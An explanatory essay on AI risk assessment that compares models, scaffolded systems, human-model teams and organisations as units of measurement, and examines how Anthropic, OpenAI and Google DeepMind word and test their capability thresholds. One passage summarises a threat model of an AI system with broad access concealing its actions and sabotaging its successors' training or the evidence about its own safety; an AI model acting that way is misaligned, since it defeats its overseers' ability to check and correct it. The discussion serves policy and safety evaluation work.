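# Models, scaffolded systems or human-model teams: choosing what an AI risk assessment measures

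## The three units and the vocabulary for comparing them

An AI risk assessment is a judgement about whether an AI model could help someone cause serious harm, such as by carrying out a biological attack or breaking into a computer network. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers base these judgements largely on tests. They compare the results with a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which a company's policy or a law requires more safeguards.

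A test result may describe the model by itself, the model plus software that lets it act, or people using either one. Measuring one rather than another can change whether the result crosses the threshold, as happened with one set of cybersecurity challenges. So an assessor has to settle the *unit of analysis*, the thing whose capability is in question, before interpreting the score.

### Models, scaffolded systems and teams

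Take a shopkeeper's annual tax return, and count it a success when the tax office accepts the return without corrections.

A *model* is the trained weights, the numbers set by training, run with only text as input and output. Given the year's figures as text, it can write a tax return, but it cannot open a box of receipts, look up this year's allowances or find out that the online form rejected line 14.

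A *scaffold* is software around the model that lets it plan, use tools, keep notes, retry and run for a long time. The simplest case is a calculator, the example in the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A *scaffolded system* is a model together with a stated scaffold, tool set and computing budget. For the tax return, the scaffold might supply scanned receipts and the tax office's website, and pass each rejection back to the model for another try. The success rate may then be very different, even though the model's weights are the same.

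A *human-model team* is one or more people of stated skill working with a model or a scaffolded system. The shopkeeper knows that the van is also the family car, which isn't on any receipt. She may also overrule a correct figure. The description has to include her skill, because a first-time filer and a retired bookkeeper using the same software are different teams.

An organisation is a larger team. An accountancy firm, for example, adds a division of labour, a partner who checks the work, and years of client files. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues that people, institutions and technology produce harm together, and it recommends a still wider unit of analysis, the *use case*, which is a specific use of AI in a specific setting. *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published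 in AI as Normal Technology, reaches a similar conclusion by considering misuse. A phishing email is mostly an ordinary email, and the malicious part is a linked page that the model never sees. This is a good argument against judging *safety* from the model alone, but a weaker one against measuring the model's *capability*. A tester can still count how often the bare model writes a correct return, as long as nobody mistakes that count for the share of shopkeepers whose returns will be accepted.

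In practice, the line between model and system is less clear than in the tax example. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy and standards documents and found inconsistent definitions of both terms. They propose that a model is the trained parameters plus the architecture needed to run them. By that definition, a fine-tuning adapter (a small set of extra trained weights attached to a model) is part of the model. The system includes a stored system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), a database that the software searches, and everything that turns a model into an agent. Filters are harder to classify because some contain trained parameters of their own.

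Under a strict reading of these definitions, even a bare text box turns a model into a system. Testers use "model alone" more loosely, to mean weights with text in and text out, and that sense is the useful one for comparing tests. Companies use "model" even more loosely. As Sun and colleagues point out, a commercial "model" often comes bundled with filters and a system prompt, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have moved from publishing "model cards" to publishing "system cards". "We tested the model" could therefore mean several things. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) concludes that a test report has to separate claims about the model from claims about the system, because the model's name does not identify what the testers ran.

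### Three choices that people run together

People choose a unit at three points. Testers choose what to measure, and whoever drafts a threshold chooses what its wording describes. The drafter also chooses what or whom the rule binds, which might be a model, a product or a company. The person or company that has to act is the *duty-holder*.

A single threshold can involve one unit in its wording, another in its test and a third in the duty it creates. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' policies, quotes a threshold for AI whose help would let someone without expertise in the field "reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon" (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear). The wording describes a person using a model. A developer could test for it by putting biology questions to the model alone, which is quick and cheap. If the threshold were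 met, the company would have to add safeguards.

The unit that raises concern, the unit tested and the unit that carries obligations can reasonably differ, but one choice can't be inferred from another. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats thresholds as a way to decide which entities carry which obligations, and accepts that a workable threshold is a compromise between what is of concern and what regulators can measure. A model's high score on biology questions does not show that a non-expert could use it to build anything; that conclusion needs a further argument. Deciding who carries the obligations doesn't settle what to test either. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that regulation should attach to the company because models change too quickly to be a stable basis for rules. A reader who accepts this can still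 want the company to test novices working with its model.

### A notation

V(h, m, s) is the success rate on a stated task when person h works with model m and scaffold s, under a fixed budget of time and money. Leaving out the person, the model or the scaffold gives the other quantities an assessor needs.

| Quantity | Notation | In the tax example |
|---|---|---|
| Person without the model | V(h alone) | The shopkeeper with the baseline tools |
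| Model alone | V(no person, m, no scaffold) | Figures in as text, a return out as text |
| Agent-only performance | V(no person, m, s) | The software completes the return unattended |
| Human-model team | V(h, m, s) | The shopkeeper works with the software |
| Uplift | V(h, m, s) − V(h alone) | How much more often shopkeepers succeed with it |

For an organisation, h stands for the whole group. The budget matters as much as the letters, because an agent with a week and a thousand dollars of computing is not comparable with a person who has an afternoon.

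In practice h is a kind of person. The same shopkeeper can't file the same return for the first time both with and without the software, so researchers randomly assign comparable people to the two conditions and compare the averages. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends calling the result a "treatment effect" because "uplift" presupposes an improvement. That objection is fair, though the formula does allow for a negative result. The same guidelines distinguish the effect of *offering* people a model, including those who ignore it, from the effect on those who use it. The effect of the offer may be the relevant figure for a company rolling out office software, but the effect of use is probably more relevant for a determined attacker, who will presumably use whatever helps.

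Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend running at least three conditions on the same tasks: people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. The AI-alone condition shows whether the people contributed anything. Suppose shopkeepers alone succeed 10% of the time, the software alone 70%, and shopkeepers with the software 60%. Uplift is 50 percentage points, but the software does better without the shopkeepers, which an assessor who ran only the two conditions with people would miss. The paper's "synergy" ratio divides the team's performance by the better of the two solo performances. Here it is 60/70, or about 0.86, and anything below 1 means that the team did worse than its stronger member alone.

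### What "alone" means: the baseline

The person in V(h alone) usually has some tools or help other than the model. The *baseline* is the set of tools and help that the comparison group may use, most often internet search without AI. If that group is allowed nothing, almost any model will appear to help a great deal.

A baseline without AI help is getting harder to arrange. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, notes that search engines now include AI and AI-written text is spreading across the web, so the comparison group may receive AI help without asking for it. Participants can also go home and consult a commercial chatbot. Both problems raise V(h alone) and make measured uplift too small. Some testers respond by limiting the group to something like "2023 level online resources", which makes the comparison cleaner, but the baseline no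 longer matches the resources people have.

Researchers also disagree about whether older AI models belong in the baseline. Narayanan and Kapoor favour assessing *marginal risk*, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. The argument for this is that holding back a new model prevents little if an equally able one is free to download. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that such comparisons let risk rise gradually. For example, if the limit is a 10-point uplift and each new model adds 6 points over the one before, no release ever crosses the limit, but after five releases people are 30 points better at the task than they were without AI.

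One baseline measures the effect of a single release, and the other measures the effect of AI as a whole. A threshold should specify which one it uses, but the guidelines on randomised trials note that thresholds often leave unclear whether the human in the comparison already has AI. Wording such as "beyond publicly available tools" does not settle this, because a freely downloadable model is arguably a publicly available tool.

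### Ratio against difference

Uplift as defined above is a difference, but Vaccaro and colleagues prefer a ratio, V(h, m, s) divided by V(h alone). Suppose a model raises the success rate on a task from 1% to 4% for novices and from 50% to 80% for skilled people. The difference is 3 percentage points for novices and 30 for skilled people, while the ratio is 4 for novices and 1.6 for skilled people.

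| Measure | Novices, 1% to 4% | Skilled people, 50% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 4 | 1.6 |
| Difference | 3 points | 30 points |
| Extra successes per 1,000 attempts | 30 | 300 |
| Ratio of the odds | about 4.1 | 4 |

A rule that drew the line at a doubling would flag only the novices, while one that drew it at 10 points would flag only the skilled group. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule of the second kind, counting an uplift as "material" only if it is statistically significant and covers at least 10% of the measuring scale. Neither answer should be treated as the natural one, because the model helped both groups about equally when the uplift is measured in odds, or successes per failure (last row of the table).

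Both measures can miss important increases in success rates. A ratio rule that requires doubling may never flag help to experts, however useful, because a success rate above 50% cannot double. A 10-point rule misses a rise from 1% to 4%, which could matter a great deal if many people are trying. Three extra points for ten thousand novices produce 300 additional successes, while 30 extra points for a hundred experts produce 30. Neither measure includes the number of people who would make the attempt, so that number has to come from another source.

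Ratios are also unstable when few people in the comparison group succeed. In a group of 100, a 1% success rate is one person. If two had succeeded instead, the novices' ratio would fall from 4 to 2, and if none had, it would have no finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues treat a baseline of zero as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the model has made an incapable person capable and that the case deserves the closest scrutiny. That is reasonable if the true baseline is zero, but a group of 100 can easily have no successes when the true rate is 1%, so a small trial can raise the flag by chance. The simplest remedy is to publish both success rates and the size of each group, so that readers can calculate whichever measure a rule requires.

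### Elicitation and red teaming

Testers choose the s in V(h, m, s), and they can choose badly. *Elicitation* is their effort to get a model's best performance through better prompts, better tools, further training or more computing time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the target at the score a motivated bad actor could reach with comparable effort. It also recommends testing without safeguards when the aim is an upper bound on risk. A model that refuses to answer scores zero, but that score is little evidence of what the model could do once someone gets past the refusal.

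The same work concedes that elicitation has no clear stopping point, because some further improvement is always available. A high score shows that the ability exists in that set-up, but a low score may reflect either the model or the testers, and a reader cannot tell which without knowing what the testers tried. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that omits the elicitation conditions is only a claim about one test configuration. Conditions matter for people too, so a novice with a week's practice on a model is a different h from one who first opened it that morning.

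*Red teaming* is a search for ways to make a model or system do something harmful or forbidden. It differs from a *benchmark*, which is a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of scoring, and from a trial that compares groups of people. A red-teamer might get the tax software to invent a deduction once in 500 tries. That flaw is worth fixing, but finding it doesn't measure shopkeepers' success rate or the uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues add that red teaming tends to stop once the harmful output appears, before anyone finds out whether a person could use it.

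## Finding the unit in a company's safety framework

AI developers set many of the current thresholds. A *safety framework* is the company policy that defines these thresholds and commits the company to a response if one is reached. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish one. These policies go beyond what the law requires, and OpenAI (2026) explains in a separate document how its practices align with laws in California and the European Union.

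None of the three companies labels its thresholds by unit, so a reader has to work out the unit from the wording. The reader can usually do this by asking who carries out the harmful act, with what tools, compared with what baseline, and for what purpose. In the notation V(h, m, s), the answers give h, s, the comparison V(h alone) and the task, respectively.

A reader can identify the unit by finding the verb closest to the harm and checking who performs that action. This works better than relying on the grammatical subject, which is nearly always "the model" or "AI systems". If the model "provides assistance" and a novice "creates" the weapon, the unit is a novice working with a model.

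### Anthropic's four thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 8 July 2026. It lists four thresholds in a table column headed "Capability or usage threshold". The word "usage" matters because one of the four depends on where people use a model. The table has no separate row for cyberattacks.

The row on known weapons covers AI systems that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and deploy them, with serious potential for catastrophe. People would do this with the model's help, so the unit is a human-model team. Anthropic's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. The row doesn't specify tools or a baseline, so "significantly" could mean more than the same graduates could do with a search engine, or more than they could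 do with last year's models.

Anthropic rewrote the row on novel weapons in May 2026, and it is much more exact. The row describes a "well-resourced team", which a footnote explains as something like a programme with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading universities. With the model, this team could take a new agent from design to release, when it would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists (Anthropic suggests there are hundreds). Another footnote defines "otherwise" as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The weapon has to be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

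In this row, the model takes the place of one scarce specialist on a team. A trial that matched the wording would compare teams with a 2023 model, teams with the new model and teams with a real specialist, all on a harmless substitute task. There are perhaps a few hundred such specialists in the world, so nobody is likely to run that trial at a useful size. Anthropic's trials with expert biologists are closer to the wording than exam questions would be.

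The row on misalignment concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity to act on their own and conceal what they are doing. The question is whether such a system, with no malicious user involved, could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects the problem to arise first inside AI companies, where a model might influence the training of its successors or the evidence about its own safety.

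Here the unit is a scaffolded system together with the access a company has given it. If two companies ran identical weights, one to draft emails and the other to change its training code without review, only the second would be near the threshold. A company could also cross the threshold by granting new permissions, without any change in the model's benchmark scores. An assessor therefore needs a list of what the model can reach and who checks its work, as well as tests of its ability to carry out sabotage.

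The last row concerns AI that could replace or greatly speed up large teams of top researchers. Anthropic mentions energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but openly states that its evaluations will cover only AI research for now, so the tests are narrower than the wording. It explains that AI research is easier to assess and probably suits current models' strengths.

Anthropic does not tie any of the four rows to a particular test. It dropped fixed tests in October 2024, saying that its most accurate ones change too often, and it now says it cannot give much advance detail about which evaluations it will base its decisions on. This is probably realistic, but it makes the wording more important, because outsiders have little else to hold the company to.

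### OpenAI's novices, experts and unattended models

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two levels. A model at "High" needs safeguards before release, and one at "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would "evolve" the framework. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite already under way. No new version appears to have come out by early December 2026.

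OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry covers nearly all of the four questions. The model must give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI defines novices as people with a basic relevant technical background. The baseline is unlimited access to the tools of 2021.

OpenAI's threshold resembles Anthropic's known-weapons row, but the differences could change a result. OpenAI's novice must have a *relevant* background, while a physics graduate would seem to qualify as Anthropic's. OpenAI's wording covers only creating the threat, while Anthropic's also includes deploying it, so a laboratory trial that ends with a finished sample covers all of OpenAI's task but only part of Anthropic's. OpenAI also specifies a date for its baseline, which is the tools available in 2021. Those tools predate ChatGPT, so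 all the help that chatbots have given since then counts towards the threshold. Some of that help would not count under the 2023 baseline in Anthropic's novel-weapons row.

The Critical threshold for biology joins two units with an "OR". A model crosses it if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to tools and equipment, it could complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle for a biological threat without human intervention. The first is V(expert, m, s) and the second is V(no person, m, s), so a developer needs two different tests to rule out the threshold.

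People play a smaller role in the cybersecurity thresholds. A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working at scale, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets (ones with decent protection). A "tool-augmented model" reaches Critical if it can find and exploit *zero-days*, flaws unknown to the software's maker, in many hardened critical systems without human intervention. It also reaches Critical if it can carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. The Critical threshold sets an absolute standard of ability, so it has no human comparison group, and its unit is a scaffolded system.

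### Where OpenAI's biology tests depart from the wording

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model it released in September 2026, rates the model High in biology. The High threshold is about novices, but in the four main tests the model answers questions by itself. OpenAI set a pass mark, or "indicative threshold", for each test.

| Question set | Pass mark | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
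|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols (108) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is rarely written down (60) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols (156) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Three of the pass marks are roughly what a scientist at the 80th percentile scored, and the 80% mark is what experts' most common answers scored. So the test has a different unit from the threshold (a model instead of a novice with a model) and a different baseline (experts' answers instead of a novice with 2021 tools).

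OpenAI justifies the substitution by arguing that practical laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting, is one of the main things novices lack, and that a model that troubleshoots as well as an expert could supply it. This is plausible, but a novice also has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it accurately and carry out the advice by hand, and the question sets don't measure any of this. OpenAI acknowledges the gap, calling the High rating precautionary and adding that laboratory studies with people may change it.

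Astra passed three of the four tests, but it passed the questions about unwritten knowledge only because OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. The 90% is therefore an upper bound rather than a measured score.

OpenAI tested for the Critical level with four prediction tasks, such as forecasting how small changes to a protein affect its function. Astra scored below the pass mark on all four, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. The tasks involved no expert and no laboratory equipment, so they did not directly test either half of the threshold. A low score is weaker evidence than it seems, because an expert working with Astra might fill in the part that the model gets wrong.

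The OpenAI framework deliberately uses automated evaluations as proxies for the threshold, and uses "deep dives" such as laboratory studies to check whether they are good proxies.

### Google DeepMind's thresholds in terms of harm

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) sets "Critical Capability Levels". In the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domain, a model reaches the level if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough uplift, in a set of reference scenarios, to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. A footnote defines the baseline for this and the other misuse levels as a world without generative AI.

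Google DeepMind describes these people by their resources, not their skill. A virologist with a small budget would presumably count, and a wealthy beginner might not, which is nearly the reverse of Anthropic's and OpenAI's distinction for known weapons. The wording doesn't specify a skill level, so someone recruiting participants for a trial would have to choose one.

Expected harm is also a different quantity from a success rate. Suppose 50 groups attempt an attack each year, and a model raises each group's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%. This adds an average of one successful attack every ten years, and the expected harm depends on how many people such an attack would injure or kill. A trial can estimate only the change in the success rate, so a capability test alone can't measure the expected harm that this threshold refers to.

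The cyber threshold has the same form but doesn't specify who receives the uplift. The model must provide "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm at severe scale, but the user could be a teenager or a state intelligence service. The framework also includes an exploratory level for manipulation. The person in that test would be the one whose beliefs the model changes, so measuring how well users perform with the model would measure the wrong thing.

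Google DeepMind writes mostly of "models", but it aims to test them with suitable scaffolding and computing power so that it can assess the systems people are likely to build. OpenAI likewise commits to testing with the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that almost never refuses, and it treats the result as a lower bound. In both frameworks, the "model" in a threshold is therefore usually tested as a scaffolded system.

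The baseline can also change partway through a decision. To judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, these companies tend to compare it with a world that has older AI or none. When they decide how to respond, they allow comparisons with rivals' current models. Google DeepMind considers what other public models can do before it accepts a risk. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, provided that it says so publicly, that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and that its own safeguards remain stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, when such a comparison is a major reason for going ahead. So a company can truthfully report that a model has crossed a threshold and still add fewer safeguards than would be expected at that threshold.

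### How OpenAI rated Astra Critical

The most thoroughly documented use of one of these thresholds is OpenAI's rating of Astra for cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached Critical. It had rated the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol only High. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it concluded that Astra meets the threshold, the first model to do so. It released the model two days later.

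OpenAI's rating covered Astra used with tools. OpenAI wrote in its plain-language explanation that Astra has these abilities "with the right tools and access". But when it restated the threshold in these announcements, it dropped "tool-augmented" and began the condition with "the model". A reader who saw only that version might think the rating was about the weights alone.

The OpenAI system card describes the tools Astra had in the tests that bear most directly on the framework's wording. Astra had to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in the kernel, or core, of an operating system. It ran in Codex, OpenAI's standard software for coding agents, at the "Ultra" reasoning setting, with web access and up to 64 subagents. It also had the source code, working copies of the software, and common research tools such as debuggers.

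The experts supervising the tests could intervene for safety and check results, but they could not offer ideas or steer the research. OpenAI contrasts this with normal practice, in which a researcher directs the agent to a promising part of the program and helps it out of dead ends. In the notation, OpenAI measured V(no person, m, s) with a generous s.

Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra needed less than 12 hours to build an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system. The request to adapt the browser attack was arguably a small human intervention, but it doesn't weaken the result much, because any attacker would soon notice that an exploit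 failed on the real product.

The benchmark evidence is less direct. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether an agent can exploit 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. But those flaws are already public, and in one case Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling another from a later year. OpenAI therefore built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and used two unknown flaws. On a further test with 22 targets, nearly all involving zero-days, Astra succeeded on 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one.

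Irregular, an outside security laboratory, also tested Astra on 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

The evidence fits the words "tool-augmented" and "without human intervention" in OpenAI's Critical threshold well. It supports the "many" in "many hardened real-world critical systems" less well, since OpenAI's own unguided tests against hardened products covered only one browser and one operating system. Irregular's agents had no access to the public internet and OpenAI's did, so the difference between their results could come from the set-up as much as from the targets. OpenAI's framework gives no number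 for "many", so the rating depends on a judgement of all the evidence. Rating Astra Critical seems reasonable, given that tests of this kind set a lower bound on ability. The UK AI Security Institute later ran its own test of Astra on a simulated company network and considers that its result supports the rating.

The benchmark results published on 1 September came from a version with special access for security work, which ordinary users do not have. So the rating describes what Astra can do with the right set-up. The public product's danger also depends on its safeguards, which OpenAI assessed separately before deciding it could release the model.

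### Thresholds for a whole company's research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, because dangerous capabilities might then arrive faster than anyone could prepare for them. The unit in most of these thresholds is an organisation, made up of the research staff, the models they use and the computers they share.

One of the two ways to cross Anthropic's threshold is for its models to be able to fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a cost "within a factor of 5". If the staff cost $500 million a year, models that could do the same work for $2.5 billion a year would qualify.

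The other way is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Capabilities would have to advance at twice both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI. It would also have to be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and better algorithms together bring a ninefold gain in a normal year, a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

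Anthropic points out that doubling researchers' productivity is a lower bar than doubling progress, because twice the input to research doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. The threshold's February 2026 wording allowed either reading, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant progress in capabilities. In July it revised the threshold again to exclude cases in which AI makes progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall rate is steady or falling.

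Suppose progress without AI tools would have slowed to half its former rate, and the tools restore it. The uplift from the tools is then a doubling of the rate of progress, but the threshold has not been reached. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend will probably continue, while the threshold should catch the start of runaway self-improvement. The choice is fair for that purpose, but it means a company could owe half of its progress to AI and still correctly report that it is below the threshold.

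Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches High when its effect equals giving each of the company's researchers a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The Critical level requires either a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which is a scaffolded system, or that the company achieves a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains this pace for several months. A company whose progress had tripled in speed would pass Anthropic's twofold threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's fivefold one.

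A model meets Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and this has made progress substantially faster than historical rates. A model that nobody has used yet cannot meet this threshold, however capable it is. A separate threshold covers models that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost.

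The choice of unit affects how much security the framework recommends. Google DeepMind expects acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone", so a thief who took only the weights would gain less. Partly for this reason, it recommends a lower level of security for the acceleration threshold than for full automation. The argument is sound as long as the workflow is hard to copy, but it would be weaker if a thief could buy or quickly rebuild similar agent software.

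### What the reported figures on AI research measure

OpenAI's evidence on this threshold comes from agents working on set tasks. According to the OpenAI system card, Astra scored 78% on a test built from 41 real bugs in the company's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. The score was below OpenAI's pass mark, and the company rated Astra below High for self-improvement. Other tasks included training small language models and entering machine-learning competitions. All of these tasks measure an agent by itself, while the High threshold is about how much more a whole research staff gets done. A better debugger would surely help those researchers, but the score doesn't measure how much.

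In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. It has published several internal figures, including an estimate, in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

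The 26% is a share of work. To meet the replacement half of Anthropic's threshold, Claude would have to be able to do all of the work, without the researchers and at a limited cost, so the estimate suggests the company is still some way from meeting it. The estimate is an imperfect measure of that distance, because Claude might be able to lead work that people have chosen to keep, and work that Claude leads under supervision still takes up people's time. It also relies on Anthropic's own models to rate how much AI contributes.

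Nobody can convert the share into a speed-up either. If the 26% took people no time and they did the other 74% at their old pace, the same work would take 74% as long, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. Time spent on supervision lowers the true figure, while Claude's help with the remaining 74% raises it. If Claude leads many small projects that nobody would otherwise have started, its share rises without saving anyone time. The increase since February is probably more informative than the level, if the rating method stayed the same.

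Other figures come closer to measuring speed, but they do not obviously agree. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Assuming that each line was as good and as concise as before, he calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree. In August, Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

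Both figures could be right if researchers produce twice as much but then have to wait for experiments to run on the same computers. Kwa's estimate could also be too high, if the extra code is longer or less useful than the old code. Anthropic's threshold refers to the rate of progress in capabilities, which neither figure measures. Kwa's estimate is a better match for OpenAI's High threshold, which refers to an assistant for every researcher.

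In an internal experiment that comes closer to testing replacement, Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Choosing the next step well is a large part of research, but a single choice is much easier to assess than a months-long project.

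Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an assessment of Anthropic's February risk report, found that the company's case relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration. Anthropic also wrote in February that confidently ruling out an earlier version of the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. An organisation-level threshold is probably the right way to describe the danger, but it makes the company being assessed the main source of the data.

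### Matching a test to each threshold

The tests in the table below follow from the wording of each threshold. Some would be too slow, expensive or dangerous to run in full. "Not stated" means an assessor has to choose a baseline before testing.

| Threshold | Unit | Baseline | Matching test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known weapons | People with basic technical training, working with the model | Not stated | Trial with such people, using harmless substitutes for each stage |
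| Anthropic: novel weapons | Well-funded team working with the model | The best AI models of 2023 | Comparison of teams with a 2023 model, the new model or a leading specialist |
| Anthropic: misalignment | Scaffolded system with the access its company gives it | None | Inventory of access and oversight, plus tests of ability to sabotage |
| Anthropic: replacing researchers | Models in place of the whole research staff | The staff's work, at up to five times the cost | Complete research projects by agents, with full costs |
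| Anthropic: doubling progress | Organisation | Expected rate, and fastest sustained rate without much AI help | Records of progress over several generations of models, with an analysis of causes |
| OpenAI: biology, High | Novices working with the model | Tools of 2021 | Randomised laboratory trial with novices |
| OpenAI: biology, Critical | Expert working with the model, or scaffolded system with laboratory equipment | Not stated | Trial with experts, and a separate unattended run on a harmless task |
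| OpenAI: cyber, High | Mainly a scaffolded system | Existing limits on the scale of attacks | Unattended attacks on test networks with ordinary defences |
| OpenAI: cyber, Critical | Scaffolded system | None | Unattended search for unknown flaws in many fully protected products |
| OpenAI: self-improvement, High | All of the company's researchers, working with the model | The same researchers in 2024 | Comparison of researchers' output with and without the model |
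| OpenAI: self-improvement, Critical | Scaffolded system, or organisation | Human scientists, or the company's pace in 2024 | Complete research projects by agents, or records of the time between model generations |
| Google DeepMind: chemical to nuclear | People with low to medium resources, working with the model | No generative AI | Trial with such people, plus estimates of attempts and harm |
| Google DeepMind: cyber | Attackers of unstated skill, working with the model | No generative AI | The same, once the assessor has chosen the attackers |
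| Google DeepMind: research acceleration | Organisation | Historical rates of progress | Company records of use and progress |
| Google DeepMind: research automation | Models in place of any AI research team at Google | The team's work, at roughly equal cost | Complete research projects by agents, with full costs |

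## Choosing the unit from the threat

Some thresholds only partly define the unit. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, for instance, doesn't specify the attacker. Government institutes or outside researchers may have no threshold to start from. In either case, an assessor can work out the unit from the threat.

Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess its risk without first defining the conditions it will operate in. The approach comes from self-driving cars, whose engineers specify the conditions a car is designed for before they judge whether it is safe. For deliberate misuse, the equivalent is a description of an attacker, their goal and the steps they would take to reach it.

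### Five steps from threat to unit

1. Name the actor and the goal.
2. List the steps that must all succeed.
3. Mark the steps that need human hands, judgement or access.
4. Find the *bottleneck*, the step that most limits the chance of completing the whole.
5. Pick the smallest unit that contains everything the bottleneck depends on.

Suppose a criminal gang wants to encrypt a company's files and demand a ransom. "A criminal gang" is too vague to test. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes each threat by its actor, target and type of attack. It grades actors on a five-point scale from hobbyists to the most capable states, and drops unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. A usable description might be "five people with professional hacking skills, attacking a firm of 50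 staff". The description has to include skill because, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out, people's prior knowledge determines how much help they need from AI.

A step belongs on the list if failing at it would end the attack, the rule Murray and colleagues use. A ransomware gang, for example, has to get into the network, run its program, spread to the computers that matter, encrypt the files and collect the money. Such a list can easily end too early. Gupta and colleagues recommend specifying the whole chain for each uplift study, and their own chain for chemical and biological attacks continues past production to include deployment and how the attackers protect themselves.

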